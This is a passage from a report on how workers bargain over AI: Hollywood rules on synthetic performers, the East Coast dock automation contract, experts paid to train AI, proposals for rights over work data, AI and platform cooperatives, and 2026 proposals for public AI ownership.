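A synthetic performer looks human but is not a copy of any identifiable person, so no individual can refuse consent or claim payment. The union therefore has to rely on collective rules.

Under the commercials contract, a producer who uses a synthetic performer alongside at least one human principal on camera pays one and a half times the fee for a day's session. The producer also pays pension and health contributions on that amount and on the fees a human would have earned while the commercial ran. However, as DLA Piper describes the rule, the producer does not pay those running fees. The example below assumes a session fee of 100 and contributions of 20 percent, and leaves out the cost of creating the synthetic performer.

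| | Human performer | Synthetic performer |
|---|---|---|
| No running fees | 120 | 180 |
| Running fees of 400 | 600 | 260 |

With the charge, a synthetic performer costs more than a human one for a small job but much less for a commercial that runs widely. To remove that saving, the charge would have to rise with the running fees, as pay for a replica does.

SAG-AFTRA was expected to seek a similar payment in film and television, nicknamed the "Tilly tax" after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that studio sources called the payment unacceptable because studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The two sides instead agreed on a test, with studios saying they did not intend to give a human role to a synthetic performer unless it brings "significant additional value" over both a human actor and a replica of one.

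The comparison with replicas could matter a great deal. A producer might argue that a scene is too dangerous for any actor, but a replica can perform it just as safely, and the actor who licensed the replica gets paid. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, says the two technologies can do nearly the same things. But the contract doesn't define "significant additional value," so an arbitrator may have to decide what it means. Damages can exceed what a human actor would have earned. The union expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, and a production that has already booked its stages may want to avoid the delay.

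Members ratified the agreement in June 2026 with 91 percent in favor on a turnout of 19 percent, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, so roughly one eligible member in six voted for it. The rule on synthetic performers deters studios because they are uncertain how an arbitrator would decide, and that effect could weaken quickly if the studios win an early case.

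### Automation on the East Coast docks

American dockers have more direct control over machines. In 2025 the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) agreed on a contract covering 24,000 people at 14 ports from Massachusetts to Texas, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*. The contract followed a three-day strike in October 2024 and runs until September 2030.

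The best-known clause bans "fully-automated" terminals and cargo-handling equipment. The contract, published by the employers' alliance, USMX (2026), defines the term as "devoid of human interaction," so the ban wouldn't cover a terminal with a few people at remote controls. The previous contract had a similar ban, according to S&P Global (2023).

Other clauses restrict employers more. Employers may not use AI or other automation for clerical work, such as recording which containers enter and leave, and they may not operate ship-to-shore cranes remotely. For most other new technology, they must negotiate staffing before buying it. The local union and the employer have 120 days to agree. If they don't, a national committee with equal numbers from each side has 30 days to settle the dispute, after which an arbitrator makes a binding decision. The union can therefore delay a machine for seven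 months or more but cannot block it permanently.

The contract permits large yard cranes that a person operates remotely. According to Fortune (2025), the deal gives ports more freedom to modernize as long as they hire people when they do. The contract requires at least one operator per crane whenever a terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. If software let one person supervise five cranes, a terminal with ten cranes would need two operators, but the contract would require ten. The employer would save little on labor and buy the cranes mainly to stack more containers on the same land.

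USMX says such cranes nearly doubled container volume at one terminal and that hours worked rose equally, according to India Seatrade News. If so, the cranes did not reduce the labor needed per container. The ILA's president, Harold Daggett, has shown members a video with the claim that automation at terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach eliminated about 600 jobs. West Coast dockers have much weaker rights over machines. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Technology Automation Fact Sheet 5* (2025) quotes their contract as barring union interference with employers' right "to utilize labor-saving devices." The contrast is consistent with the idea that staffing rules protect jobs, but both figures come from parties to the dispute, and the ports differ in much more than their contracts.

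East Coast dockers also have a right to income that grows with trade. Since 1960, employers have paid royalties on containers that ILA members don't pack or unpack. For a container with 20 tons of cargo on a fully containerized ship, they now pay $40 toward extra payments to dockers and $50 toward dockers' health care, and they also pay into smaller funds. West Coast dockers, by contrast, received a fixed sum under their 1960 agreement. But the first East Coast royalty is still $1 a ton, and inflation has cut its value by about nine-tenths since 1960.

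Enforcement has already proved difficult. If an auditor finds that a terminal has broken the technology rules, the terminal must pay $10,000 a day into the local royalty fund, and dockers may stop work if the terminal refuses to acknowledge the violation. In August 2025 the ILA sued the Virginia Port Authority for interfering with the contract, over automated cranes at Norfolk that it said had arrived without the required consultation. The authority, the state agency behind the company that employs the dockers, argued that it was not the employer and did not have to recognize the contract.

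In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the case, Chirls reports in *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation*. The union may file it again, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the cranes were allowed. The case does show that a union can find it harder to control automation when the employer doesn't own the port, because a contract that binds the dockers' employer may not bind whoever decides to install the cranes.

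The contract also raises pay by 62 percent over six years, which will give employers more reason to resist renewing the staffing rules when they expire in 2030.

### Experts who train AI for pay

Many professionals now sell their expertise to AI developers individually, without a union. They write difficult questions, grade a model's answers or do sample tasks for it to learn from. In October 2025 TechCrunch reported that Mercor, which recruits such experts, was paying its contractors a total of more than $1.5 million a day. Bloomberg reported the same month that OpenAI had hired more than 100 former investment bankers at $150 an hour to build financial models and write instructions for its AI.

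Pay varies widely, and Ajunwa notes that Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour for labeling offensive text to help make ChatGPT safer. In all these cases the buyer pays once and keeps the result. Unlike the actors in the Ethovox agreement, the sellers have no claim on later revenue from the model.

The market for experts who train AI seems to meet the conditions under which, in Cullen and colleagues' model, individual sales of data hurt other workers. Suppose 100 bankers each earn $15,000 for training an AI that then lowers the pay of 10,000 bankers by $1,000 a year each. The profession gains $1.5 million once but loses $10 million a year. Each seller is still better off accepting, because a banker who refuses gives up the $15,000 and the developer hires someone else.

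The high rates for bankers reflect what they could earn elsewhere in the same hours, not the damage to their colleagues' pay, so the rates are not evidence against this fear.

It is less clear whether the sales have reduced other professionals' pay. Early studies of freelance websites found that AI reduced the demand for writing, but those models had learned mostly from text that developers collected from the internet rather than bought. The $10 million loss in the example is an assumption. Colleagues could gain from the sale if the AI makes bankers more productive and clients want more of their work. A useful test would compare pay in professions where developers bought a lot of training work with pay in similar professions where they bought little, and it would have to include people who never sold any work.

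### Proposals for rights over work data

Most workers have neither a Hollywood union contract nor an offer from Mercor. Their employers can usually record their work and use the records without paying them extra. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson call this unpaid capture of workers' know-how "expertise theft" and want the law to give workers more protection against it.

Ajunwa calls such data "captured capital." She points out that consumers often get something for their data, such as a discount, while employers pay workers only for their services. She proposes three legal remedies. The law could treat the data as workers' investment in automating their workplace and give them part of the gains. It could create a system for workers to license their data to firms. Or it could make firms that automate with workers' data pay into a fund for a guaranteed income. The first and third would give workers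 income but no say in the employer's choice of technology. Licensing could also give them some control if they were free to refuse.

*US politics is busy debating public AI ownership* (2026), from Britain's Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), warns that many standard software contracts let the supplier train AI on data about how a customer's staff do their jobs. IFOW found that most British firms were unaware of this. One multinational consumer goods company called handing over such data an "existential threat" because its purchasing and distribution methods were the core of its business.

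Some AI developers have promised not to train on business customers' data by default, so the risk that a supplier will train its AI on a workplace's know-how depends on the supplier and the contract. Where that risk exists, employers and workers share an interest in keeping their know-how from the supplier. They may still disagree about whether the employer can use that know-how to train its own AI.

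RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026), from a group that promotes new forms of ownership, proposes giving people whose data trains a model a share in it. A 2021 memo circulated among Anthropic's leaders, and later made public in a lawsuit, had already suggested paying data producers a fraction of a model's profits. RadicalxChange says no AI company has adopted the idea, because a company that paid would have to compete with others that train on the same material for free.

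Shares in a model would give contributors a lasting right to income, though not necessarily a vote on how anyone uses the model. Contributors might also not keep their shares for long. RadicalxChange notes that ordinary Russians who received shares in state companies in the 1990s quickly lost them to well-placed buyers, and argues that a collective body should therefore hold the public's stake in AI. Workers who received tradable shares in a model would face the same risk.

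### Measuring one person's contribution

All these proposals require a way to work out how much each person's data is worth. Ajunwa doesn't specify one, but notes that American law mostly values property individually, while work data may be valuable mainly in bulk.

RadicalxChange argues that payments need only be fair between groups of contributors. It cites work by Glen Weyl and Raul Castro Fernandez that uses two measurements developers already make. Scaling laws, which relate the amount of training data to a model's performance, indicate how much of the model's value is due to data. The data mixture, the proportions of material from different sources, indicates how to divide that value among the groups. Suppose a model earns $1 billion, data accounts for 30 percent of its value, and nurses' records make up 1 percent of the mixture. The nurses as a group would receive $3 million, or $30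 each if there were 100,000 of them.

This makes the calculation feasible, but a source's share of the mixture may not reflect its value. A small set of expert records could make a model useful in hospitals, while a large set of ordinary web pages adds little. Developers also choose the mixture and have reasons to keep it secret, so contributors would need a right to inspect it.

Hollywood's contracts mostly avoid the problem of measuring each person's contribution to an AI's output by requiring payment for use. A producer who uses an actor's replica owes the actor at least a day's pay. This works when the output is recognizably one person's, but a nurse can't identify which part of a chatbot's answer came from her notes.

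### When self-employed people bargain together

Actors and screenwriters can set minimum rates because American labor law treats them as employees when they work for studios. Independent contractors, however, can violate antitrust law if they agree on a common price. This restriction affects many of the people whose work trains AI, including illustrators, novelists and the experts whom Mercor recruits. The sellers who would gain most from a union under Cullen and colleagues' model often risk breaking the law if they form one.

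RadicalxChange proposes a narrow exemption that would let groups of rights holders negotiate with large AI developers and go to binding arbitration if talks fail. Congress gave farm cooperatives a comparable exemption in 1922. The Trump administration's legislative framework for AI also urges Congress to let rights holders bargain together. A similar bill for news publishers has repeatedly passed the Senate Judiciary Committee but has never reached a vote of the full Senate. The European Commission's 2022 guidelines already let many self-employed people without staff bargain collectively over their working conditions.

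An exemption for rights holders wouldn't necessarily help employees, because their employer usually owns the copyright in the reports they write, whereas novelists usually own the copyright in their books. Employees can legally bargain together, but they may have nothing to license unless a new law or a contract gives them rights over their work data.

### Data from somewhere else

Even a well-organized group has little bargaining power if the buyer can get similar data elsewhere. A developer that can't buy American nurses' records might hire nurses abroad or train on records of imaginary patients generated by an existing model. A license fee in one country could encourage developers to collect data where people are paid least. Ajunwa warns that a labor market without borders leaves workers vulnerable and sees a role for the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency that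 sets labor standards.

Rules on how AI is used are harder to avoid in this way. The East Coast dock contract bars AI from clerical work no matter whose data trained it, and a studio must justify using a synthetic performer even if no union member's face was in the training set.

A union contract's rules on AI use apply only to employers that have signed it and to the kinds of work it covers. Production can therefore shift to formats that a union's strongest terms don't cover, such as micro-dramas, which are very short serials made for phones. SAG-AFTRA's 2026 agreement lets the union ask for talks if the major studios begin making micro-dramas regularly. If the talks fail, the union can publish recommendations for actors to consider when they negotiate on their own.

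## Cooperatives and worker-held AI

Hollywood writers and actors and East Coast dockworkers bargain over AI that someone else owns. Other workers have tried to own the AI, the data behind it or the platform that assigns their jobs. Several of these attempts ran short of money or customers before anyone could tell whether worker-owners would build different tools.

### Taking part of the pay in shares

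An early plan for worker-owned AI concerned the people who label training data. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, a company might pay workers to mark which photographs look alike and then train a model on their answers. Sriraman, Bragg and Kulkarni (2017), in *Worker-Owned Cooperative Models for Training Artificial Intelligence*, proposed letting workers accept less cash for such a job in exchange for shares in the finished model, so that they would earn royalties from a tool that replaced their labor.

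Suppose a developer offers $10,000 for a set of labels, and the workers instead take $7,500 in cash plus 10 percent of the model's revenue. They recover the $2,500 they gave up once revenue reaches $25,000. If the model also eliminates labeling work that paid $10,000 a year, its revenue must reach $100,000 a year for the royalties to replace the lost pay.

The plan gives the workers a share of the gains from replacement but does not discourage it. They get the same 10 percent whether a customer buys the model to help its staff or to dismiss them, and the workers earn more if the model replaces many people elsewhere.

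The researchers also surveyed 31 Mechanical Turk workers, who were willing to give up 25 percent of their earnings for a stake in a model's future performance. According to Co-op News' *Could Amazon Mechanical Turk workers own artificial intelligence technology?*, nearly half would give up some pay for a 50 percent chance of getting twice as much back, a bet that breaks even on average. But the survey was very small and the money was hypothetical. About half of Mechanical Turk's workers earned less than $5 an hour in 2016, so many would have had little to invest.

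Sriraman and colleagues foresaw difficulty in finding a market for the models, paying for the training and dividing the royalties fairly. Researchers are still working on how to divide the royalties. *Towards Value-Constrained Credit Assignment in Fully Delegated AI Cooperatives* (2026) proposes a scheme in which each member gives a software agent some data and a list of unacceptable uses, such as military deployment. The agent works out how the data would change the shared model and filters out changes that conflict with the list. The cooperative then estimates how much the remaining changes improve the model and divides revenue accordingly.

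Members could presumably also object to uses that would replace their colleagues, which would give them a right of control as well as a royalty. But each member's contribution is hard to measure when members know similar things. Suppose a model scores 50 without two members' data and 80 with either or both. Removing one member's data leaves the score at 80, so measured this way each member contributed nothing, although together they added 30 points.

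The worry behind the 2017 plan persists. In a survey of American data workers published by the union CWA, 52 percent believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36 percent to replace their own.

### Selling drivers' data

A data cooperative does not need its own AI model. *Data Cooperatives* (2025) defines it as an organization whose members voluntarily contribute data, control its use together and share the benefits, while each member still owns their personal records. Driver's Seat, which Hays Witt and Matt Schumwinger founded in 2019, tried this arrangement with ride-hailing and delivery drivers.

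Drivers used a free app to track their hours and earnings. The cooperative analyzed the data to help them earn more and sold the combined records to governments for transport planning. It planned to pay the drivers dividends once it made a profit, according to DRK Foundation, one of its backers. Axios' *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* (2021) confirms that cities were the intended customers.

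By March 2024, the Platform Co-op Directory listed Driver's Seat as having 10 members and being in a phase of "reflection and introspection," with finding funding and competing for market share as its main challenges. Later that year, *Worker Data Collectives as a means to Improve Accountability* (2024) described the cooperative as part of the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, which helps drivers and researchers investigate gig platforms. The data project therefore continued after the plan to make money from it ended.

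The business had two weaknesses that were probably hard to avoid. Some cities, including New York and Chicago, require ride-hailing companies to disclose trip data, so a city could get much fuller records by passing such a rule than by buying data that drivers had volunteered. The drivers also couldn't withhold trip data from Uber, which already had its own record of every trip. In Cullen and colleagues' model, workers gain bargaining power from data only if they can withdraw it.

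Pooled data has been more useful as evidence. In *FairFare*, Calacci, Rao and colleagues (2025) describe a tool they built with a Colorado drivers' union to estimate platforms' "take rate," the share of a fare that the company keeps. If a passenger pays $40 and the driver gets $24, the take rate is 40 percent. Over 18 months, the project collected data on more than 76,000 trips from only 45 drivers.

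The union had failed to pass a transparency bill in 2023, and some organizers thought legislators trusted the companies' lobbyists more because the lobbyists could cite internal data. Organizers told Calacci and colleagues that FairFare helped them shape and pass a new bill in 2024. The researchers were evaluating their own tool, and nobody knows whether the bill would have passed without it. Still, 45 drivers were enough to give the union its own figures to cite, whereas a business selling traffic data would need far more drivers.

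### The Drivers Cooperative

The Drivers Cooperative in New York aimed to own the whole platform. It launched publicly in May 2021, when hundreds of drivers received ownership certificates. By 2022 it had recruited more than 9,000 drivers, completed 165,000 trips in a year and brought in $6.1 million, according to Tortorici's *The Blown Head Gasket Effect* (2026). Far fewer drivers depended on it for work. In The Workers Lab's *Innovator Update*, its founder said the business supported more than 200 drivers.

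The cooperative raised about $3 million from foundations, lenders and more than 1,000 individual investors. Its competitors made about $1.5 billion a year in gross profit in New York, according to The Forge, so they made more in a day than the cooperative had raised. An app for passengers has to track every car, match it with a rider within seconds and plan routes. Engineers who could build one charged $150 to $200 an hour, while drivers earned perhaps $20 to $40. The cooperative spent $600,000 on the platform in 2022 alone, and the app still had serious faults.

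The software mattered even more because the cooperative guaranteed drivers $30 an hour if they followed certain rules. A driver who made $200 from trips in an eight-hour shift, for example, would get another $40. *The Rise and Fall of NYC's Driver-Owned Ride-Share* (Khafagy, 2024) reports that the limousine software the cooperative first used recorded trips but not working hours, so staff had to track hours with spreadsheets and phone calls. Three drivers told Khafagy that they hadn't received the guaranteed rate.

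The leaders replied that they had paid about $225,000 in such top-ups by November 2023, along with $9 million for trips. A former driver said earnings were only $15 or $16 an hour after expenses. Both accounts could be right, because The Forge puts vehicle costs at about half of what drivers make.

The cooperative still struggled financially after its ridership grew. In its first year it needed about 1,400 rides a day to break even and had 700, according to OnLabor's *Paving the Way for Rideshare Cooperatives*. By late 2023 its leaders reported 15,000 trips a week, or more than 2,100 a day. But its business had shifted to transporting people with disabilities under a public program, where it depended on subcontracts, and its software costs had risen. That December, one driver calculated that engineering and maintenance cost nearly $50,000 a month, all the money left after paying the drivers.

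The money problems made the members' disagreements worse. Nine to eleven technical staff quit together in mid-2022, complaining of a toxic environment, while the cooperative's president, Erik Forman, said they had refused to answer to drivers. In May 2023, 16 members of an elected drivers' board called for Forman to leave. Their board could only advise, since a separate board of directors made the final decisions, but he stepped down that October. In December his successors declared a 90-day state of emergency and extended their own terms by three years, although the bylaws didn't provide for either.

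When Tortorici tried to book a ride in New York in April 2024, the cooperative's app did not work because the cooperative had stopped paying for the Google services it relied on. That summer, fewer than 50 people drove for the cooperative full time, and about as many drove occasionally. Meanwhile, the engineers were repairing the app for drivers in other cities. The New York cooperative elected a new board in September 2024 and was using its app again a year later.

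The Drivers Cooperative - Colorado, a related cooperative, had similar trouble on a smaller budget. It had more than 500 member-owners and spent $8,500 a month on its app, according to its fundraising appeal. It suspended service in April 2025 because of technical faults, according to Denver7's *Drivers Cooperative Colorado relaunches with new app and expanded services*. It resumed in July with technology from TADA, a Singaporean ride-hailing company, according to Westword. The members owned the business but used another company's software, much as the plywood cooperatives bought the same lathes as other plywood makers.

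### Cooperatives and royalties for AI work

Stanford University's Daemo was a marketplace for online tasks like those on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Researchers and online volunteers began building it in 2015, with rules that workers and clients would help to set. Clients would first test a task on a few workers to find and fix unclear instructions. Workers they rated highly would get first choice of their later tasks. The design gave workers some control over the marketplace, but no stake in the models that clients trained with their answers. Daemo remained a research project and never became a serious rival to Mechanical Turk.

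Karya, an Indian nonprofit that grew out of research at Microsoft, pays people in rural areas to record speech and do other tasks for AI developers. Time reported in 2023 that it paid workers at least $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage, and paid them again if it resold their data. It capped each person's earnings at around $1,500, roughly a year's average income, so that more people could take part. Karya puts part of the 2017 plan into practice without requiring workers to give up any pay. But the workers have no claim on the earnings of a model trained on their data, and they don't own Karya.

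READ-COOP comes closest to a lasting AI cooperative. It owns Transkribus, which turns scans of handwritten historical documents into searchable text. A user corrects a few dozen pages, trains a model on them and pays for the software to read the rest. The University of Innsbruck developed Transkribus with European research grants, and in 2019 its users and developers formed the cooperative to keep it running. More than 200 archives, libraries, universities and individuals have joined.

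READ-COOP avoided two of the New York drivers' main problems because public money had paid for its early technology and many of its owners were already customers. But the owners are mostly institutions, and an archive's employee does not get a vote by transcribing letters there, so Transkribus is better evidence for ownership by users than for ownership by workers. General-purpose AI has also become good at reading old handwriting, which may make a specialized service harder to sell.

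### Why these projects struggled

| Project | Outcome | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's Seat | Became part of a research project by 2024 | Capital, customers |
| Drivers Cooperative, New York | Nearly collapsed in 2024, operating in 2025 | Capital, product, governance |
| Drivers Cooperative, Colorado | Suspended and relaunched in 2025 | Product |
| Daemo | Remained a research project | Customers |
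| Loconomics | Closed | Too few workers joined |

Loconomics, a worker-owned website for services such as dog walking and tutoring, was one of the models for the 2017 proposal. Its founder recalls in Grassroots Economic Organizing's *The Slow Demise of Loconomics* that its biggest fans were academics and people interested in sustainable economics, rather than the workers it was meant to serve. Members paid $20 to $40 a month, according to The Nation's *Can Worker Coops Make the Tech Sector More Equitable?*, which is a lot to charge before a website has brought in any clients.

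Lack of capital looks like the first cause in New York, because it left the cooperative with a poor app, which led to conflict between drivers and engineers. Better bylaws might have contained the dispute, but the cooperative would still have lacked the money for the software. Tortorici warns, however, that one case isn't enough to separate the effect of money from that of management. He has counted more than 60 inactive platform cooperatives worldwide, but many investor-owned start-ups also fail, so the count alone doesn't show that worker ownership was the reason.

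Both driver cooperatives also lacked bargaining power with Uber, which did not need the New York cooperative's app or Driver's Seat's records. A cooperative with loyal customers, such as READ-COOP, can survive without such power, but it has little influence over how larger companies use AI.

### A model for each worker

Some companies now propose that individuals, rather than cooperatives, should own AI. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine founded Workshop Labs in 2025 to develop a model for each user, trained on that person's own work and under their control. They had argued in an essay series, *The Intelligence Curse*, that people will lose economic and political power if companies and governments no longer need their labor.

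A developer can make such a model by starting with a general model and training a small set of additional numbers on, say, an insurance adjuster's past reports. These numbers can fit in a fairly small file, so thousands of people can share one general model while each has a separate file. The adjuster could then charge insurers to use the personal version and keep the file.

The adjuster's fee would depend on how much better the personal model was than a general one. If a general model's report is worth 80 to an insurer and the personal model's is worth 100, the adjuster can charge at most 20 more than the general model costs. If the general model's report improves to 95, the most the adjuster can add falls to 5. The insurer could also train its own system on the personal model's reports, unless a contract forbids it and the adjuster can detect a breach.

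Many employees would also struggle to get the training data, because their employer owns the reports they write. And if thousands of adjusters each have a similar model, an insurer can play them off against one another, the problem Cullen and colleagues found with individual ownership of data. An adjuster whose model can handle a hundred times as many claims might do very well, but mostly by taking work from other adjusters.

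*Training AI to be Loyal* (2025) describes a way for a group to own a model that other companies run. The owners of a model called Dobby hold secret "fingerprints," which let them check whether a copy is theirs. Companies that host it sign an agreement and put down a deposit, which they lose if they break the rules. The developers want the model to eventually work only with the owners' cryptographic permission, but that requires further research. The technique could protect a workers' cooperative as easily as a group of investors, but it doesn't determine which of them owns the model.

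### Open-weight models

Scholz and Tortorici argue in *Cooperative AI?* that AI's enormous demand for resources effectively shuts cooperatives out. Open-weight models weaken that argument, because a cooperative can download a model that someone else trained at great expense. This largely removes the second problem that Sriraman and colleagues foresaw. A cooperative that runs the model on its own machines can also keep its members' know-how from an AI supplier, and the developer can't raise the price of the copy or take it away.

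The cooperative still has to pay for computers to run the model, people to maintain it and a way to find customers. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that data cooperatives last only when they also arrange for computing power. Similarly, maintenance and engineering were still using up the New York drivers' income long after the first version of the app existed.

Employers can download the same model, which may speed up replacement. In the earlier example of the worker who earns 80, if a free model lowered the cost of automation from 90 to 70, an outside owner would automate the job but a worker-owner would not. Open weights therefore make ownership matter more in this range, but they don't change who the owner is. Employers already have customers and often work records, so they may be the first to benefit.

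Worker-owners could still compete with an employer who automates the task at a cost of 70. The employer would lose money by charging less than 70, while members who could earn only 60 elsewhere would be better off charging 70 than leaving. They might do even better by using the model as an assistant. Their advantage over the employer disappears once automation costs less than 60.

Free models therefore help most where workers already have their own clients and records, as a partnership of translators or a small design cooperative might. They help a warehouse employee much less, because the employee would still need to persuade the employer to use a different system. Scholz and Tortorici think the most plausible route is for public institutions, cooperatives and social movements to share ownership. Sharing ownership could pay for computing power, though the drivers' cooperative shows how hard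 it is for groups with different interests to govern even one app.

### Political proposals in 2026

Other proposals would give people a stake in existing AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed moving 50 percent of the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund that would pay every American a dividend, according to The New Republic. IFOW reports that President Trump and OpenAI have also supported the principle that the public should share in the companies' financial value, but says Britain can't simply copy the idea because most of the companies are American.

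If the companies paid out $100 billion a year, half of it divided among 340 million Americans would come to about $147 each. An accountant who had lost her job to AI would get as much as someone whose pay had risen because of it. Half of the stock might also carry enough votes to influence the companies, but a fund that pays dividends has a financial reason to favor whatever is most profitable, including automation. The New Republic's essay proposes going beyond a dividend by making displaced workers owners of the machines that replaced them. It suggests employee shares and public stakes in models and computing power but doesn't explain how owners would choose which machines to build.

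California has taken a more cautious step. The Miami Herald reported that Governor Gavin Newsom had told agencies to explore "universal basic capital," which the newspaper described as letting citizens invest in companies through public wealth funds. The State of California's *Executive Order N-6-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on May 21, does not use that phrase. It mentions "universal access to capital" only in connection with the state's existing savings accounts for children.

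The order calls for studies and recommendations. The state's labor agency had 180 days to review support for displaced workers, including severance and compensation in "stock or other forms of equity." The business development office must look for ways to support worker ownership and examine the regulations that hinder it, possibly including the $1,000 limit on most cooperative members' investments. The labor agency also had until October 15 to study how union contracts deal with AI. The order creates no enforceable rights, so it gives workers no claim to shares or a vote.

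The order also calls for ways to encourage developers to build AI that serves the public good, including programs that would use part of AI companies' revenue to pay for projects "that otherwise would not be pursued based solely on market incentives." Guaranteed access to computing power is another option. An assistant for home care workers and a system that automates public services might both qualify, since the order doesn't favor either. The money would favor tools that help workers only if workers had a say in choosing the projects.
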